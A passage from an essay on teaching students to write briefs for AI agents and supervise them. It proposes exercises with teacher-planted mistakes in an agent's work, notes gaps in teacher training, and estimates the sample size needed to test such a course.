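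Writing a good brief also takes practice. Teachers give instructions as part of their job, but in Riahi and colleagues' workshops, the chatbots they got matched their purpose only 59% of the time. Students could practice by writing a brief, predicting what the agent will do with it, and comparing the prediction with the result.

Woollaston and colleagues describe an agent that plays the role of a beginner so that the student can teach it. A teacher could turn this into a supervision exercise by planting mistakes in the agent's work. The student would have to find each mistake, decide whether to pause or correct the agent, and check that the correction worked. Because the teacher knows where the mistakes are, she could count how many the student misses and how often the student stops the agent for no reason.

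The people who would teach such courses may need training first. According to ClassCloud, none of 15 American school district leaders mentioned teacher training programmes in interviews as a source of AI training.

To test a course, a school could teach it to one of two groups, then give both groups the same agent runs with the same planted faults. If the course raised the share of students who catch a given fault from 28% to 51%, the improvement in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, researchers would need about 67 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One class split in half would be far too small, so several schools would have to take part. A second test a few weeks later, without the agent, would show whether the students can still do the work they have learned to check.
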